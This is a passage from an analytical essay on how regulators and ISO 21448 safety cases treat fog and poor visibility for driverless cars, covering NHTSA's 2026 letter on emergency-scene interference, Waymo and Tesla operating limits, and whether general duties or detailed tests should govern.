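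| New UN Regulation (pending) | As a competent and careful driver would choose | Unsafe places undefined in the April draft | Mainly a matter for the safety case | Mainly a matter for the safety case |
| British Act (not fully in force) | As careful and competent drivers would choose | No list in the Act | No figure in the Act | The licensed operator must respond to problems |
| California's 2018 rules (overhaul began in 2025) | Reasonable for weather and visibility, under general traffic law | As the company's plan describes | No general figure | Largely left to the company |

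### How a safety case treats fog

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as fog shortening a lidar's range. In its terms, as Koopman and Widen set them out, the short range is a performance insufficiency and the fog is a triggering condition. The European rules use the same idea and list fog, rain, shadows and sunlight as possible causes of danger in a system that is working properly.

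Under ISO 21448, engineers look for dangerous combinations of conditions they don't yet know about and reduce them until the remaining risk is reasonable. For example, they might find that thin fog and a wet road together hide a cyclist who would be visible in either condition alone. They can then improve the sensors, make the car slow down, or exclude the combination from the car's operational design domain. If they exclude the combination, the car must be able to recognise it.

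A safety case presents the argument and evidence that the system is safe for a given use in given surroundings. For fog, the company would have to show that the car estimates its detection range well, slows down to match, and stops in an acceptable place when it can't continue. A fleet that enters 1,000 fog banks a year and recognises 99% of them in time misses ten. If 1% of the missed fog banks contain an obstacle that the car then hits, the fleet has one such collision every ten years on average. That estimate depends heavily on the 99% figure, which, as with the track tests, would need about 300 independent trials without a failure to support it. Five cars in the same fog bank don't count as five independent trials.

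The result also depends on what counts as acceptable. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe". ISO 26262 refers to society's moral concepts, while the European rules compare the risk with that of human-driven vehicles in similar services and situations. In fog, many people drive too fast to stop within the distance they can see, so a comparison with average drivers would be lenient. The British and UN rules use a stricter comparison, with a careful driver. Fog illustrates the argument in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) that engineers, regulators and lawyers need a common understanding of safety and risk.

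### The United States

The United States has no general performance standard for unsupervised driving, in fog or otherwise. In a July 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA said it had begun developing such standards and drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. A federal standard normally requires a proposal and a public comment period, so one is unlikely to have taken effect by December. Until one does, NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, as in its inquiry into how Tesla's driver assistance system performs in poor visibility.

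On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent a letter to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, a term from ISO 21448, and said emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. It said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions.

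Popa (2026) notes in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that NHTSA specified no penalties, but said it would use its enforcement powers against developers who ignored significant safety concerns. Its letter to the companies also gives no measure of success, such as how soon a car must clear the way for an ambulance. A company could reduce blockages by making its cars more likely to move, but in smoke or fog those cars might then drive into the emergency scene.

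Remote assistance has no federal standard either. In March 2026, Senator Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff, asked NHTSA to investigate, partly because the companies' limits on signal delay differed (Markey, 2026).

### Limits that companies set themselves

Companies decide for themselves when the weather is too bad to drive in. Waymo says it has clear guidelines on when its cars operate in local conditions, but its description includes no visibility threshold. When the cars detect poor grip, they slow down and adjust how they accelerate and brake.

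Unlike a lower speed, a pause stops the service and takes the cars off the road. A pause has to begin early to prevent stranded cars, as Waymo's did before the second San Francisco storm of November 2026 but not before the first. Some early pauses will turn out to be unnecessary.

Tesla limits the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin. The service opened in June 2025 with rides until midnight, and Tesla later moved closing time to 10 pm. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that on 3 October 2026 Elon Musk announced an extension to 11 pm. Musk said the main remaining problem was pets that are hard to see at night, and that Tesla was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

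A closing time is a crude way to avoid driving in the dark. In Austin the sun sets at about 7:15 pm in early October and 5:30 pm in early December, so the cars drive in the dark for more than three hours in October and about five in December. The limit reduces the number of dark miles, which helps somewhat, but if the cameras really can't detect small dark animals, the cars may miss a grey kitten at 9 pm just as they would at midnight. A limit based on measured light, or a lower speed on unlit streets, would address the problem more directly. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Musk's claim, which Potter quotes, that cameras can see very well in the dark with the right processing.

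On 3 September 2026 Tesla also began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal standards. The audit is not about fog, but the missing controls matter when a car gets stuck. The police officer who drove a Waymo car out of an ambulance's way in Austin couldn't have done the same with a Cybercab unless Tesla had supplied another way to move it.

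### When fog forms during a trip

A company can check the forecast before it sends out a car, but fog can thicken while the passenger is on board. Suppose a fleet's limit is an optical range of 100 m and the range is falling by 20 m a minute. A car that sets off when the range is 300 m reaches the limit after ten minutes. If the trip takes 15 minutes, the car has to stop before it reaches the destination.

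To finish every 15-minute trip in such fog, the company would have to stop sending out cars once visibility fell to 400 m. That would cancel many trips on days when the fog never gets much thicker. Even this limit would not be enough for a car that drives into a dense fog bank, where visibility can fall from 300 m to 50 m within seconds.

The European rules require a car to anticipate leaving its domain, which should lead it to turn off early. But they also require a minimal risk manoeuvre once it reaches the limit. If a fog bank covers a district, every car of the same model there may reach its limit within a few minutes and look for a place to stop, much as the five Waymo cars did in San Francisco in 2023. Several cars stopping at once can block a street, even if the rule is sensible for a single car.

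A manufacturer can avoid some of these stops by including dense fog in the domain and making the car drive very slowly in it. It would then have to prove that the car is safe there, which takes more work than excluding the fog. The rules allow either choice, so a manufacturer can simplify its safety case by choosing a narrow domain, even if that leaves more cars stopped in the road.

### Detailed requirements or general duties

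General duties apply to situations that nobody foresaw. A duty to drive carefully, for example, rules out stopping in front of a fire station or driving into floodwater, even if no regulator listed either case in advance. General duties also leave companies free to choose their sensors. UNECE lists China, the United States, Britain and Canada among the countries that welcomed the new rules, and these countries probably could not have agreed on a single set of tests. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, supports the rules but treats them as a beginning, not as proof that the technology works.

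A general duty to drive carefully is hard to check from outside the company. If a company says that its car drives as carefully as a competent person in fog, checking the claim requires knowing how far away the car can detect a pedestrian, and companies rarely publish that distance. Two approval authorities could also accept very different safety cases.

Detailed requirements are easier to enforce, and American law requires objective standards. But a fair fog test is hard to design, because two fogs with the same optical range can affect a lidar differently. Manufacturers may also tune their cars to detect the dummy used in the official test. A fixed minimum visibility would be worse, because it would unnecessarily restrict a car with excellent radar and might be too lenient for one with only cameras.

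A general duty backed by a few measured results is probably the better approach. A regulator could require each company to publish the distance at which its car detects a person in dark clothes in several densities of fog, and to show on a track that the car slows enough to stop within that distance. The track test would check whether the car hits a dummy, and leave the choice of sensors to the company. The regulator could also set a maximum time for a stopped car to clear a live lane, shorter on a motorway than on a side street, and require companies to report each time they exceed it.
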